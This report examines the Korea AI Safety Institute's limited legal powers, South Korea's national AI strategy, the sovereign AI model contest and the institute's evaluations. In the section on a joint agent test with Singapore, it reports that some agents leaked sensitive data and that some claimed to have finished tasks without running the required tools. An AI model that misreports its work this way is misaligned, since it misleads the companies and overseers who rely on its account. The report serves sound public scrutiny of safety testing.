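# The Korea AI Safety Institute and South Korea's national AI strategy

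## What is the Korea AI Safety Institute, and what powers does it have?

The Korea AI Safety Institute is a South Korean public research body that studies the risks of artificial intelligence and tests AI models for them. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees both institutes and runs most Korean AI policy. Since 2025, under President Lee Jae-myung, that policy has aimed to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, a goal the government calls "AI G3". The same minister is therefore responsible for testing Korean models for danger and for helping them compete.

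### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and Britain, the United States and Japan each set up a public body to work on testing the most advanced models. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. The Korean government formally committed to creating its own institute there, according to a September 2024 report by Yoo, Noh and colleagues for the Software Policy & Research Institute, a state think tank.

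In October, then-President Yoon Suk Yeol's government submitted its plans for the institute to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the prime minister, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened about six weeks later with Kim Myung-joo as its first director. At the ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research organisations signed a memorandum of understanding to form the Korea AI Safety Consortium. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that they promised to cooperate on policy research, evaluation and development.

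Kim had just returned from San Francisco, where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched with ten members, including South Korea. He told reporters that agreements would follow with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, which have their own institutes. The new institute's list of risks covered technical failures such as bias and invented answers, misuse such as deepfakes and hacking, and loss of human control over AI systems.

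### Who answers to whom

The president is at the top of the chain of authority and chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries. Below the president are the science minister, then ETRI, then the institute. The institute is a unit of ETRI and has no separate legal existence. On the day the institute opened, The Asia Business Daily described this position as a limitation, mainly because of the small staff that came with it.

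The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists three working sections under the director, alongside a research support section. The policy and international section studies AI safety policy, works with AI safety institutes abroad and handles AI risks to national security. The "AI safety framework" section classifies risks, develops methods for measuring them, runs evaluations and builds the infrastructure they need. The third section does fundamental research.

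National priorities determine which risks the Korea AI Safety Institute puts first. Its *AI Safety Assessment* page gives as examples models that could help someone develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. Safety institutes elsewhere share these concerns. The Korean institute also does work that is less usual for a testing body, such as forecasting AI's effects on employment and advising companies on foreign regulations.

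### What Article 12 gives the institute

The institute is slightly older than the law that provides for it, the AI Basic Act, which is South Korea's general AI law. A parliamentary committee approved the bill on 26 November 2024, the day before the ceremony in Pangyo, and the full National Assembly passed it on 26 December. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these dates and notes that the Act merged 19 bills. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

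The Act both promotes the AI industry and addresses AI safety. Its opening article lists protecting human rights and dignity and "strengthening national competitiveness" as purposes, in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET, 2025). Much of the text concerns subsidies, training data, data centres and start-ups. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes the Act's early resemblance to European regulation partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency.

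Article 12 deals with the institute. Its purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. The tasks, as ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists them, are to analyse risks, to develop standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and to cooperate with other countries. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that likes the Act's industrial half and dislikes most of its regulation.)

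Commentators' descriptions of the AI Basic Act differ on whether Article 12 requires the government to have an institute or only allows it. ITIF writes that the article "establishes" the institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Act calls on the minister to "establish, designate, or operate" the bodies it names, including the institute. The OECD's short summary describes the Act as "establishing" an AI Safety Institute, while its longer overview says the Act provides the "legal basis" for one. "Legal basis" is the most cautious of these phrases and fits the history best, since the institute had been open for a month when the Assembly voted. The enforcement decree, a government regulation that the Assembly does not vote on, sets out the details of how the institute operates. A future government would therefore have considerable room to shrink the institute without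 amending the Act.

Article 12 keeps the institute within ETRI rather than making it an independent agency. It gives the staff no right to demand a model from a developer or to hold up a release when a test goes badly. The statute's layout reflects this. In the official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 12 is in Chapter II, next to the articles on the national AI plan, the presidential committee and a policy research centre. The safety duties that companies owe to the ministry are in Chapter IV, and the ministry's power to investigate companies is in Chapter V.

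Although ITIF opposes heavy regulation, it argued in September 2025 that the Assembly should amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use, track failures and publish its findings. In return, the Assembly would drop the Act's reliance on computing power as a sign of danger. An amendment became law on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, but it dealt with other matters. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* mentions a new name and wider mandate for the presidential committee and a legal basis for AI research institutes. The new articles on research institutes are listed in the Act's chapter on technology and industry.

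### The safety duties, and who enforces them

Article 32 of the Act covers the most powerful models. Companies whose systems exceed a certain size must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also run a risk-management system that can detect and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results to the science ministry, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains.

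Size is measured by the total computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as additions and multiplications. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁶. The ministry compared this with California's threshold, which is the same, and the European Union's, which is a tenth of that, at 10²⁵. The draft also provided for risk criteria, so computation alone would not decide whether a system was covered. The final decree came into force together with the Act. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, its criteria are the 10²⁶ figure, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

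A rough calculation gives a sense of how high this bar is. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each fragment of text it reads. A model that uses 500 billion parameters at every step and trains on 15 trillion fragments would need

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

That is more than four times the European threshold and less than half the Korean one. A company could build a very large model by Korean standards and still have no obligations to the ministry under Article 32.

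Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that officials called the legal safety duties for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) a world first, although the ministry's own draft had cited the European and Californian thresholds as examples to follow. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, was more modest and spoke of starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

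The science ministry, rather than the institute, enforces the Act. Under Article 40, its officials may investigate a company they suspect of a breach, enter its premises, examine its records and compel it to hand over data. If they confirm the breach, they can order the company to stop and correct it. This is something like a power to halt an unsafe practice, but the ministry can use it only after investigating a suspected violation, and it does not depend on the results of the institute's tests.

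Fines go up to 30 million won, about 21,000 US dollars. ITIF and the Future of Privacy Forum list three offences that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI where the Act requires it, failing to appoint a domestic representative (for some foreign companies), and disobeying a corrective order. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds refusing an inspection. None of these lists includes neglecting the safety duties in Article 32. A developer that did no risk assessment would be fined only if the ministry investigated, confirmed the breach and issued a corrective order that the developer then ignored. Even the maximum fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The Act's only prison term, of up to three years, is for people who leak business secrets they learned while carrying out duties under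 the Act.

These enforcement powers are mostly unused in the first year. When the ministry announced the draft decree, it said there would be a grace period of at least one year for fines. According to the International Trade Administration, officials are also generally holding off on investigations during 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Counted from the day the Act took effect, the minimum grace period runs until late January 2027. Meanwhile, companies can take questions to a help desk that the ministry runs through the Korea Software Industry Association.

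### "Not a regulatory agency"

Kim Myung-joo has never claimed regulatory powers for the institute. "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency," he told reporters at the opening, where he also promised that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they went global. He hoped that the Basic Act, then still a bill, would be compatible with the European Union's AI Act. A few weeks later, in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, he said that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential, so it could not use bad publicity to put pressure on companies.

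The director gave much the same account two years later. In *AI Risks Are Only Beginning*, an interview by Kim Dong-won (2026) published on the news site ZDNet Korea on 19 November, he said that the institute neither licenses releases nor stops them. Its staff assess the risk and supply the evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do. He said that access to models was still a problem. Companies do not let the institute test their models just because its staff want to, he explained, and securing access before release would take diplomacy and changes in the rules. A director has an obvious interest in asking for more access, but he was also admitting that his own institute's reach is limited, and his account is consistent with the Act's division of powers.

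The institute also still had a commercial role. Kim told the interviewer that testing in Korea must not add to companies' burdens, and that he wanted other countries to accept Korean results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market. Supporting companies is long-standing policy. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* page lists "Supporting Korean AI companies in the area of AI safety" as one of three missions, alongside the scientific understanding of AI safety. Its *AI Safety Policy* page offers companies advice on international evaluations, certification and compliance with foreign regulations.

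The two purposes are often compatible. A Korean developer who wants European customers has to satisfy European rules, and a competent domestic tester makes that cheaper. Foreign institutes will accept Korean results only if the tests are rigorous, so the export goal is also a reason to test well. And because the institute cannot compel companies to share their models, it has to be useful to them to get any access.

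If an important Korean model did badly in a test, the institute's staff would have evidence that could damage a company they exist to help, and whose goodwill they might need for their next test. They could take the evidence to the company and to the ministry. The ministry, which is also paying Korean companies to build such models, would have to decide what to do.

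## What does the national AI strategy want, and what place does it give to safety?

The national AI strategy supports the "AI G3" goal and assigns the most work to the science ministry. It treats safety as a way to protect the public and win trust abroad. It gives the Korea AI Safety Institute a task of its own, due by the end of 2026, but no new powers over AI developers.

### From Yoon's committee to Lee's

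The "top three" goal is older than Lee's presidency. Yoon launched the National AI Committee in September 2024, two months before the institute opened, and announced that South Korea would reach the top three by 2027. Lee took office in June 2025, kept the goal and replaced the committee with the National AI Strategy Committee, which started work on 8 September 2025.

Its members agreed the outline of a national plan that day and held about 100 meetings over the next three months, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026). They had a draft by November, explained it to 330 organisations in December and invited public comments. The committee approved the final version on 25 February 2026. The plan covers 2026 to 2028 and also serves as the basic plan that the AI Basic Act provides for.

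Many of Lee's changes concern scale. The government had planned to acquire at least 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) by 2030. The committee judged that too little for a top-three country and moved the deadline to the end of 2028. A National Growth Fund of more than 150 trillion won, about 105 billion US dollars, will help finance data centres, Korean AI chips and growing AI companies. The Financial Services Commission, which oversees the fund, has instructions to make AI's share as large as possible.

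Lee's government also wants models built in Korea. The committee argues that public services are coming to rely on AI, and that using foreign models for them puts security, the economy and control over data at risk. The science ministry has until the end of 2027 to obtain internationally competitive models through the sovereign AI project, which funds Korean companies to build them. Government AI projects would then use these models by default. In 2026 the government promised free AI to all 51 million residents. If such services run on Korean models, a flaw in one model could affect most of the population.

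The National AI Strategy Committee has ways to make ministries cooperate. The plan assigns each recommendation to a ministry and sets deadlines for nearly all of them. The committee is also designing a system for grading every ministry's AI policy, and from 2027 the grades will affect budgets, research funding and the government's annual performance reviews. Because those reviews affect bonuses and promotions, the committee calls them the strongest influence on how ministries behave.

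The plan grades ministries on five groups of indicators: their capacity to carry out policy, use of data and AI, handling of feedback, cooperation with others, and results that the public notices. Safety is not one of the five. A ministry can expect credit under several of them for deploying AI quickly, but it has no obvious way to earn credit for delaying a system to test it further.

### Ninety-nine tasks

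The Action Plan has three pillars, which divide into 12 areas and 99 tasks. The tasks contain 326 recommendations.

| Pillar | Areas | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An ecosystem for AI innovation | Computing and data infrastructure; next-generation technology; skilled people; AI models; regulatory reform | 35 |
| AI transformation across the country | Industry; public services; regions; culture; defence | 45 |
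| Contribution to a global "AI basic society" | AI basic society (sharing AI's benefits among all citizens); global AI initiatives | 19 |

The science ministry leads on 121 of the recommendations, followed by the education ministry with 32 and the industry ministry with 31. The timetable is very tight, with 266 recommendations due by the end of 2026. Of those, 81 were due by the end of March, five weeks after the committee approved the plan.

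Safety governance is task 99 of 99, in the global initiatives area of the third pillar. The tasks are not ranked, so the last place proves little by itself. The choice of area is better evidence of how the committee sees the subject. The neighbouring tasks deal with international standards, diplomacy and help for Korean companies abroad. In the short summary at the front of the plan, this area consists of spreading a Korean agenda at the United Nations and AI summits and building an AI hub for the Asia-Pacific region, with no mention of safety.

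### What the plan asks of the institute

The National AI Strategy Committee opens Task 99 by calling keeping the public safe a top priority for the country's survival and prosperity, and cites disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as threats. It then argues that winning the race in AI safety technology means winning "the global competition for trust", and that this would lay the foundation for a new economic and security order that benefits Korean citizens and companies.

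Protection and reputation can pull apart when a Korean model does badly in a test, and task 99 contains no rule for that case.

The recommendations are fairly specific. By the end of 2026, the science ministry and the institute must produce a plan for developing safety technology and for evaluating advanced AI continuously throughout its life cycle. This would go well beyond a single test before launch, which cannot cover later updates or new uses. The institute must also set up a joint research initiative, including staff exchanges, with its counterparts in countries such as the United States, Britain and Japan. Building on that work, it must lead the development of an "AI safety framework" compatible with regulation elsewhere, also by the end of 2026. The foreign ministry must take the lead on global safety norms by the same deadline, through bodies such as the OECD and the G7.

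Task 99 would not give the institute access to models or the power to delay a release, and it sets no figure for staff or money. A continuous evaluation system needs access, staff and money, though perhaps not the power to delay releases. The science ministry's plan will have to provide what the system needs, or the system will depend on companies' goodwill.

Under Task 13, the science ministry must found a "national superintelligence institute" by the end of 2026 to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) and other technology that could decide the global race. Its plan must cover top researchers, funding, guaranteed independence and any laws the institute needs. The committee evidently understands that a strong research body needs these things, but it asked for them for the institute that will build advanced AI. The safety institute,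 which is meant to study the risks of such systems, remains a unit of ETRI.

### Safety work in other hands

Several other ministries have testing duties of their own under the plan. The table gives the main ones, along with the institute's.

| Work | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for safety technology and life-cycle evaluation of advanced AI (task 99) | Science ministry, with the institute | End of 2026 |
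| AI safety framework compatible with foreign rules (task 99) | The institute | End of 2026 |
| Continuous security checks on Korean-built models (task 10) | Science ministry | End of 2026 |
| Safeguards against AI agents that malfunction or misuse their permissions (task 10) | Science ministry and the privacy commission | End of 2026 |
| Simulated attacks on public-sector AI (task 11) | National Intelligence Service | Mid-2027 |
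| Certification of AI products' performance and stability (task 28) | Industry ministry | Mid-2027 |
| Impact assessments for government AI (task 54) | Interior ministry | End of 2026 |
| Methods for assessing the reliability of medical AI (task 90) | Health ministry | End of 2026 |
| Design of a system for testing AI used in schools (task 96) | Education ministry | End of 2026 |

The reasons for safety measures vary by ministry. Government AI needs impact assessments because a biased or faulty system could violate people's rights when it helps decide on welfare or recruitment. The industry ministry's certificate is meant to encourage sales, since companies will buy AI more readily if somebody has vouched for it. Tasks 10 and 11 treat safety as a security issue.

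Dividing the work this way makes sense for specialised uses, since health officials, for example, know more about hospitals than the institute does. The division is harder to understand for dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. The institute's priorities include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, yet task 11 gives the lead on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI to the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. The agency is to work with the science ministry and others on technology and international cooperation. The task does not mention the institute, though it could contribute through the ministry.

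By the end of 2026, the science ministry must build a system for continuously checking the security of Korean models and have a plan for continuously evaluating the safety of advanced AI. Neither task includes an explanation of how the two fit together, even though a model that an attacker can trick into ignoring its safeguards is both a security problem and a safety problem.

Schools may get the strictest rule. An annex to the plan describes a safety certificate for educational AI that would cover bias, invented answers and the protection of children's data. Only services that pass would be allowed into classrooms. So the committee is willing to make passing a test a condition of use, at least where children are concerned, but it proposes no such condition for releasing the most powerful general models.

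### Clarifying the rules before adding to them

In task 34 of the plan, the National AI Strategy Committee says the AI Basic Act's regulatory provisions are not clear, fair or practicable enough, or consistent enough with international rules. It writes that its members first considered postponing the Act, but settled for amending it later because of practical constraints, including the need to negotiate with the National Assembly. The changes it wants include less paperwork and lighter duties for companies that use AI in their products. But it also wants the Act to protect everyone affected by AI, not only its users.

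The committee turned this attitude into a general policy at its third plenary meeting on 6 November 2026, where its full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, presided. Legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's whole four-year term, as Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *"AI Legislative Framework" Puts the Basic Act First*. This was nearly five times the monthly rate, and it gave the committee a reason to act because overlapping bills could easily impose contradictory requirements on companies.

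The resulting legislative framework sorts AI laws into four fields: developing AI, spreading its use, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. *AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that ministries should amend the Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Defence and national security are an exception because the Basic Act does not cover them. The committee also allowed for separate laws where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

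For companies, the framework favours clarifying existing standards over creating new duties. But if the misuse of AI poses a real and present risk to people's lives, bodies or basic rights, and existing law cannot deal with it, the government will legislate quickly.

This is a reasonable way to handle harms that appear gradually and that lawmakers can correct, but it is less suited to the dangers that justify having a safety institute. An evaluation is most useful when it reveals a dangerous capability before anyone has been hurt. Whether such a result would count as a risk that has become real is debatable, and a company facing a costly new duty would argue that it does not. The exception also concerns misuse by people, so its wording does not clearly cover a system that escapes its operators' control without being misused.

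Amending Article 12 of the Basic Act to strengthen the institute would follow the committee's preferred route, since it needs no new law. But an amendment that obliged developers to hand over models for testing would conflict with the committee's preference against new duties. The Assembly remains free to legislate as it likes, but that preference will have some influence in practice because the committee will help ministries apply the framework when they draft AI laws and will monitor whether they do so.

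### The superintelligence task force

The same meeting created seven task forces for problems that involve more than one ministry. Three report directly to Ha: one on opportunities for young people, one on international AI cooperation and one on the national response to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The other four cover resilience to cyberattacks, AI in culture and entertainment, training data, and a complete Korean supply of AI from chips to services.

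Most of the targets Kim Dong-won reports are concrete. The group on Korean technology must verify at least ten combinations of domestic models and AI chips, then develop three services and deploy them at five or more sites. The data group must find a way to secure at least a trillion tokens (the fragments of text and other data that models learn from). By March 2027, the cybersecurity group must prepare a system for diagnosing AI security and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery in AI data centres.

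The superintelligence group has until June 2027 to identify ten tasks to add to the Action Plan. It is meant to prepare the country for an age of superintelligence, which could mean safety research, economic policy, a faster programme to build such systems, or a mix of these. Kim Dong-won's report mentions no role for the safety institute in the group. The committee still had to agree with the ministries on members, performance measures and schedules before the task forces started work at the end of November.

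The institute would be an obvious member, since its researchers already study loss of human control over AI. Under the Action Plan, the laboratory for building superintelligence should exist by the end of 2026, six months before the task force names the measures for coping with it.

### The institute as a diplomat

The institute is most clearly useful to the strategy in diplomacy. Other countries' safety institutes need a Korean counterpart, and the government needs people who can discuss test methods as well as treaties. The institute's joint work with Japan, including a workshop, fits task 99 closely. Countries that test models in languages other than English have good reason to compare methods, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Japanese.

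The plan places this work within a larger diplomatic effort. The National AI Strategy Committee wants South Korea to act as a "global coordinator" that narrows the differences between major countries' rules. The foreign ministry was to choose embassies as AI hubs by mid-2026 and give each a "global chief AI officer" with authority over the country's scattered cooperation channels. The government seeks joint research and business ventures with the United States, the European Union and others that it describes as sharing Korea's values. It offers emerging economies training and projects on problems such as climate and health.

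Agreements with foreign AI companies matter more directly to testing. In 2026 the Korean side signed them with Google DeepMind in April, OpenAI on 17 June and Anthropic on 18 June. Since the law gives the institute no right to demand a model, it can examine an unreleased one only with the developer's consent. Relying on consent to protect the public has limits, because a company can let an agreement lapse and usually knows far more about its model than the people asking to test it.

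In November, five months after the Anthropic agreement, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, still described access to models as a problem. So the institute had evidently not gained dependable pre-release access from the three agreements.

Kim hopes that South Korea could evaluate models as a third country between the United States and China. American and Chinese developers have little reason to accept an evaluation by the other's government, and a tester that both sides trusted could be valuable to everyone else who has to choose between their products. The plan's mention of a global coordinator suggests a similar aim.

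The obstacles are considerable. Task 99 names the United States, Britain and Japan as the institute's partners, and Chinese companies might not regard a member of that group as neutral. American companies might hesitate to show unreleased models to an institute that was also courting their Chinese rivals. The ministry that oversees the institute is also paying for Korean models that it wants to sell against American and Chinese products. Kim himself says that the idea is still a wish.

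## What does the institute check in the sovereign AI project and beyond?

The Korea AI Safety Institute evaluates the safety of models in the sovereign AI project and tests many others from Korea and abroad. Under the project's published scoring, a bad safety result cannot eliminate a team. As of August 2026, the institute had not tested any model before its release.

### From five teams to three

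The sovereign AI project is a contest between teams of companies. The science ministry compares their models about every six months and drops the weakest. The aim is to end South Korea's technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign models, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *Four Elite Teams' Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The state provides GPUs, buys data for the teams to share and helps pay for the data they prepare themselves. *"Free for the Whole Nation"* (Yoon Hee-jung, 2026) puts the project at 530 billion won, about 370 million US dollars.

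In August 2025 the ministry chose the first five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG's AI research arm, NC AI and the start-up Upstage (Werner, *South Korea Selects Five Elite Teams for National AI Foundation Model Project*, 2025). It made its first cut on 15 January 2026, dropping the Naver and NC teams (The Asia Business Daily, *First Dropouts from the National AI Selection*, 2026). It then held an extra selection round and added a team led by another start-up, Motif Technologies (The Korea Times, *National AI model project race heats up*).

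On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, which had competed in one stage, and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, which will get more of Nvidia's B200 chips, as Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SKT and Upstage Make the Top Three*. Motif at first accepted the decision. Nine days later it filed an objection, although it had ruled out competing in the third stage, according to Yoo Seon-hee (2026) in *Motif Reverses Itself*.

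The third stage should be the last, with two winners in early 2027, according to Park Jong-jin's *Upstage, LG and SKT Reach the Final Stage* (2026). But Yoo Seon-hee's *Will the "National AI" Contest Change Again?* reports that ministry officials were already reconsidering the format the day after the August result, out of concern that a contest among Korean companies may not produce a model that can compete globally. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) raises the possibility of putting all the support behind a single large model.

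### What earns points

The ministry marked the second stage out of 100. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *Detailed Second-Stage Results Released*, gives the parts and the scores:

| Part | Points available | Average of the four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| International index (Artificial Analysis) | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| National benchmark (NIA) | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
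| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

The international index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It combines nine tests, which Seo lists in *Upset in the Global Benchmark*. They cover professional tasks, banking, coding, scientific reasoning and long documents, among other things. One factors in how often a model invents facts, but none measures whether a model will help someone do harm.

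Only the national benchmark, run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, lists safety by name. Its seven areas are mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The ministry's breakdown gives one combined score for all seven, and Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, describes the NIA evaluation as confidential. If the areas counted equally, safety would be worth a seventh of the benchmark's 15 points, or about 2.1 points out of 100, but the real weight could be higher or lower.

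On the same assumption, a model with full marks in the other six areas and zero for safety would have scored 12.9 out of 15, slightly below the four teams' average of 13.05.

The whole NIA benchmark did little to separate the teams. Four scores that average 13.05, with none above 13.4, cannot include one lower than

(4 × 13.05) − (3 × 13.4) = 12.0.

First and last place were therefore at most about 1.4 points apart, compared with 5.0 points in the user evaluation. Motif lost despite having the best score on the international index. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said it had done badly on usability, which carried considerable weight (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026, *Even the Benchmark Leader Is Out*).

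The scoring has one minimum standard, independence, which broadly means that a model is the team's own work and does not rely too heavily on someone else's. The experts checked this alongside their marking. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* describes technical, policy and ethical sides to the check. Neither that article nor Seo's mentions a minimum standard for safety. The experts could have marked a team down for an unsafe model under a heading such as technology or wider impact, but the published criteria did not require them to.

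The ministry published these details only because people complained. At first it did not say which teams led or what they scored, arguing that announcing this in the first stage had stigmatised the other teams. It released the information two days after the result, but still did not release total scores or an overall ranking.

In August, the criteria for the third stage could still change. Seo reported in *Ministry Considers Changes to Third-Stage Evaluation* that officials would consult the three remaining teams. The immediate worry was "benchmaxxing", which means training a model to do well on a particular test. An American data company had reportedly offered to raise contestants' scores. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, but critics replied that it sees only a model's answers and cannot tell how a team trained the model.

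On 1 September, Seo collected proposals in *How to Run the Third Stage* from academics and executives, who wanted a wider range of benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and help for the losing teams. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University came closest to proposing a safety requirement, saying that a sovereign model should meet Korean needs in security as well as in language, culture and manufacturing.

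### The institute's part, and its parent's

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, told Kim Dong-won in November 2026 that his staff had carried out the safety evaluation for the project. The published interview does not give the evaluation's date, the models tested or the findings. The ministry's account of the second stage attributes the benchmark that included safety to the NIA and does not mention the institute. The institute's evaluation therefore seems to have been separate from the contest's scoring.

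A private evaluation can still be useful. A developer who learns that a safeguard fails in Korean can fix it, and may be more open with a tester who has no say in the ranking. But the public cannot tell whether any team received a warning or acted on it.

The institute's parent body, ETRI, competed in the project as a member of the NC AI consortium. ETRI said in its webzine that it was the only government-funded research institute selected. Its language, audio and image researchers helped build a 100-billion-parameter model for industry. From August 2025 until the ministry dropped the consortium in January 2026, ETRI housed both the state's AI safety testers and some of the developers in the contest.

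ETRI's article does not mention any rule for keeping the two groups apart. There is no sign that anyone behaved improperly, and NC was among the first teams eliminated. If the institute did its testing after that, the two roles never overlapped. Still, a company might hesitate to show an unfinished model to one unit of ETRI while another was helping a rival. A public rule on who at ETRI may see models and test results would remove much of that worry. It would also be useful after this contest, because ETRI will go on developing AI.

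### Forty-two models and one scorecard

Most of the institute's testing takes place outside the contest. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026, an average of two to three a month. According to Lee Na-yeon's *AI Safety Institute Moves Towards Publishing Model Results* (2026), the list included the models' names and what the institute had tested them for, but no scores.

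The number of evaluations alone is weak evidence of their quality. Asking a model a fixed set of questions takes far less effort than watching an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) work through a long job, yet each could count as one evaluation. The institute does work on the harder problems. Electronic Times reporters who visited in the autumn for *Korea's "AI Safety Test Site"* (2026) found it testing Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents.

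Results have been published for only one named model. On 29 December 2025 the science ministry announced what it called the country's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5, made by the internet company Kakao. The institute worked on the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body. Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model, and Mistral 0.3, a French model from the company of the same name, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

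The comparison somewhat favors Kanana because both foreign models dated from 2024 and were well behind the best available by the end of 2025. Beating them shows that Kakao had reached a reasonable standard for an older generation of models, but it does not show how Kanana would compare with its newest competitors. The test was also useful to the ministry, which wanted to show that South Korea could evaluate advanced systems with its own tools.

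In *Can't verify safety before launch?*, a Money Today article, the ministry defends its publication record by saying that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It counted two by Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France or Australia. The British figure looks too low, since the same article describes a report by Britain's institute on an OpenAI model.

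Lee writes that the institute's caution had led some people to question what it was doing. People in the industry suspected that it was also staying silent because detailed results would reveal how far Korean models, including those in the sovereign AI project, differed from the leading foreign ones. If they are right, the ministry's interest in promoting Korean models has limited what the public learns about their safety. But this is speculation by outsiders, and companies' wish for confidentiality could explain the silence equally well.

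Kim promised in June 2026 to publish as much as possible from then on, a change from his policy of confidentiality when the institute opened. But he said a company can refuse publication, and the institute may hide the names of some models. The company with the worst result has the most reason to refuse, so the published results could make models look safer on average than they are. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing how many evaluations companies asked it to withhold.

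### What agents do with other people's data

The institute's most detailed published work is a joint test with Singapore's AI safety institute that examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information. The two institutes first described the test in January 2026, in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), and the Korean institute posted the full report on 15 June. Lee says this was effectively the first time the Korean institute had released detailed figures and recommendations.

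The researchers gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, serving customers and navigating websites. According to Singapore AISI, the tasks covered five kinds of leakage risk. For "data awareness", an agent has to recognise that information such as a password is sensitive, and for "audience awareness", it has to tell colleagues from outsiders before sharing anything.

This test checked whether agents given ordinary instructions would reveal a secret by mistake while doing their jobs, whereas many security tests check whether an attacker can trick a model into revealing one. For example, an agent might set up a new employee's accounts correctly and then copy the password into a message that the whole office can read. A test that checked only whether the accounts worked would miss the leak.

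Agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled the data, so Singapore AISI concludes that completing the task correctly is not enough to show that an agent is safe. Lee describes many cases in which an agent's actions did not match its apparent understanding. Some agents also claimed to have finished a task without running the tools it required. A company that relied on the agent's account would miss that failure.

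The report identifies the models only by letter, so a company choosing an agent cannot use it to compare products. It is mainly useful for its method, since there is no settled way to test agents. The institutes had to agree on the main features of the agent before they could compare results. They also found that people and automated graders could judge the same task differently, so the exact leakage rates are less reliable than the general finding that competent agents can mishandle data.

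Kim notes that safety results can also vary by language. The institute has built its own Korean-language test data, and OpenAI agreed in June to use it in joint evaluations.

### Before release or before use?

In August 2026 the science ministry told Money Today that the institute had evaluated 42 models and tested none of them before release. The newspaper found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to inspect a model before its release. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce one.

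Three months later, Kim said one achievement of the institute's first two years was its ability to examine AI before it goes into service. He said its staff had taken part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before AI was put to use there.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. A developer releases a model when it first lets the public use it, but an organisation such as the Assembly may adopt that model much later, and the institute can assess the system before staff there start using it. Kakao is a harder case because it develops models as well as using them. If the institute assessed a Kakao service that ran on an existing model, both statements are true. If it tested a new model before the public could use it, either it did so after August or the ministry was mistaken. The institute more likely assessed a service that ran on an existing model, since Kim said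 in the same interview that he still lacked access to models before release.

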